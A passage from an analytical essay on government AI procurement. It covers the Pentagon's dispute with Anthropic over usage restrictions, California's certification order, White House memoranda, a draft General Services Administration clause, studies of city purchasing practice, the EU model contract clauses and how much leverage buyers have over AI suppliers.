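Neither side has changed its position. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, and complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Those limits would be much broader than the two restrictions Anthropic insisted on, according to Lin's account of the negotiations.

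### What other American purchasing rules ask for

California moved in the opposite direction a month after the federal ban. On 30 March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to develop certifications in which companies that want state contracts would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. The order also lets the state make its own assessment of a company that the federal government has labelled a supply chain risk, so California could keep buying from it.

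None of the order's safeguards is aimed at catastrophic risk. California addresses that risk mainly through a 2025 law, SB 53, which requires large frontier AI developers to publish how they manage it. The state could strengthen the law by making compliance a condition of state contracts. The Pentagon's experience with self-assessed cybersecurity suggests that the order's certifications will achieve little if officials collect them without checking them.

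In April 2025, the White House budget office issued two memoranda that replaced President Biden's AI rules for federal agencies outside national security. One requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they use it, assess its effects and monitor it afterwards. High-impact uses include some that affect critical infrastructure and public safety, so the requirement could help prevent a serious accident with a system an agency runs. The other memorandum, on purchasing, tells agencies to avoid dependence on one supplier and to stop suppliers from training public models on the government's private data without its consent.

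A third memorandum, from December 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must ask suppliers for documents such as a model card and an acceptable use policy. The model card is meant to help agencies check for political bias, though they could also learn something about dangerous capabilities from it. None of the three memoranda sets a condition on catastrophic misuse or on loss of control over a model.

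The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for many agencies, went further in a clause it proposed in March 2026. The draft would have let the government use AI for any lawful purpose and barred a system from refusing work because of its supplier's policies. Read literally, it might have barred a system from refusing to explain how to make a virus more dangerous, if an agency had a lawful reason to ask.

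### What happens inside purchasing offices

Procurement rules only work if buyers apply them. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees in seven American cities and found that many AI acquisitions bypassed formal solicitation, the stage at which a city invites bids and sets conditions. A department might, for example, accept a free trial or buy something too cheap to require competitive bidding. Suppliers also often failed to cooperate when employees tried to understand the harms a system might cause.

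For *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024), Zick, Kortz and colleagues asked officials in Brazil, Singapore and Canada about rules already in use. They examined two checklists, one from the Canadian government and one from the World Economic Forum, and found problems with expertise, how risks were categorized, and transparency. They warned that such procedures could become performative. For example, an official can tick a box without understanding the supplier's answer.

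Both studies describe a period when many of the tools were fairly narrow, but later evidence suggests that the problems have persisted. Participants in techUK's March 2026 workshop made similar complaints, and AI features that sellers switch on in existing products never go through the purchasing office. The federal requirement to collect model cards is some progress, but it doesn't provide agencies with staff who can interpret them.

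### Europe's model clauses

A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published model contract clauses for AI in 2023, so that buyers would not have to write their own, and updated them in March 2025. The clauses build on terms that Amsterdam wrote for algorithms in 2018. The full version is for systems that EU law classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who receives benefits, and a lighter version covers other systems.

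The full version turns most of the law's requirements into duties that the supplier owes to the buyer. The supplier has to manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep records, allow human oversight and make the system accurate and secure. The buyer can audit the supplier's compliance. A city can therefore enforce the contract itself without waiting for a regulator to act. The clauses leave price, payment and many liability issues to the rest of the contract.

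They address harm to health, safety and fundamental rights from the system the public body is buying, and have no specific term on catastrophic risk. Like most private contracts for AI, they would reveal little about a developer's unreleased models.

The clauses are voluntary, and there seems to be no public count of the contracts that include them and no comparison of suppliers with and without them. Amsterdam's early terms show that a public buyer was willing to write such clauses into its purchasing. It would help if the network asked its members how often suppliers accept the audit clause and how often anyone uses it.

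### Leverage, enforcement and politics

The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic gave it little leverage by itself, because it was worth at most $100m a year. That was a tiny share of Anthropic's revenue by July 2026, though presumably a larger one in February, when revenue was lower. The department's leverage came mainly from its influence over other customers. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue. Even $2bn would be 20 times the contract's maximum yearly value. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high because it was suing over its losses, but the government offered no evidence against the figure.

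Private buyers can't copy most of this. A bank can stop buying from a developer, and it can use a flow-down clause to stop suppliers from using the developer's model in their work for the bank. If it told them to stop using the model in work for other customers too, they would probably refuse, and several banks that made this demand together could face a competition case like the one against Brazil's soy traders. Lin's ruling suggests that even a government can go too far with such demands.

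The department also enforced its demand far faster than most private buyers do. Active, the sportswear company, kept ordering from factories with serious violations for months, whereas federal agencies began to drop Claude within hours. They could move this fast partly because the order came from the top and applied to every purchasing office. A company whose chief executive gave a similar order about an unsafe supplier could presumably act quickly too, if it had another supplier ready.

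Even so, the threat did not change Anthropic's position. Under the compliance condition, a supplier that cared only about profit should have given in to avoid losing billions, unless it expected to lose even more in customers or staff by agreeing. Anthropic said the restrictions were part of why it existed. A supplier with such commitments is harder to push in either direction. But the buyer can still get what it wants from a competitor, as the Pentagon did, so a safeguard can survive a determined buyer only if several suppliers insist on it.

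The government also depended on Anthropic more than it claimed. The military used the company's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC. In April, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model to find security flaws. If a private buyer can't do without a supplier, its threats will probably look similarly uncertain.

Governments seem promising buyers in theory because they have some reason to consider harm to the public, but they also have other aims, and an election can change which ones they pursue. The US government replaced its AI purchasing rules within three months of a change of president, and a supplier that had invested in meeting the old rules had no assurance that the investment would pay off. A private buyer could offer more stability by writing a safeguard into a five-year contract, with a fee for removing it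 early.
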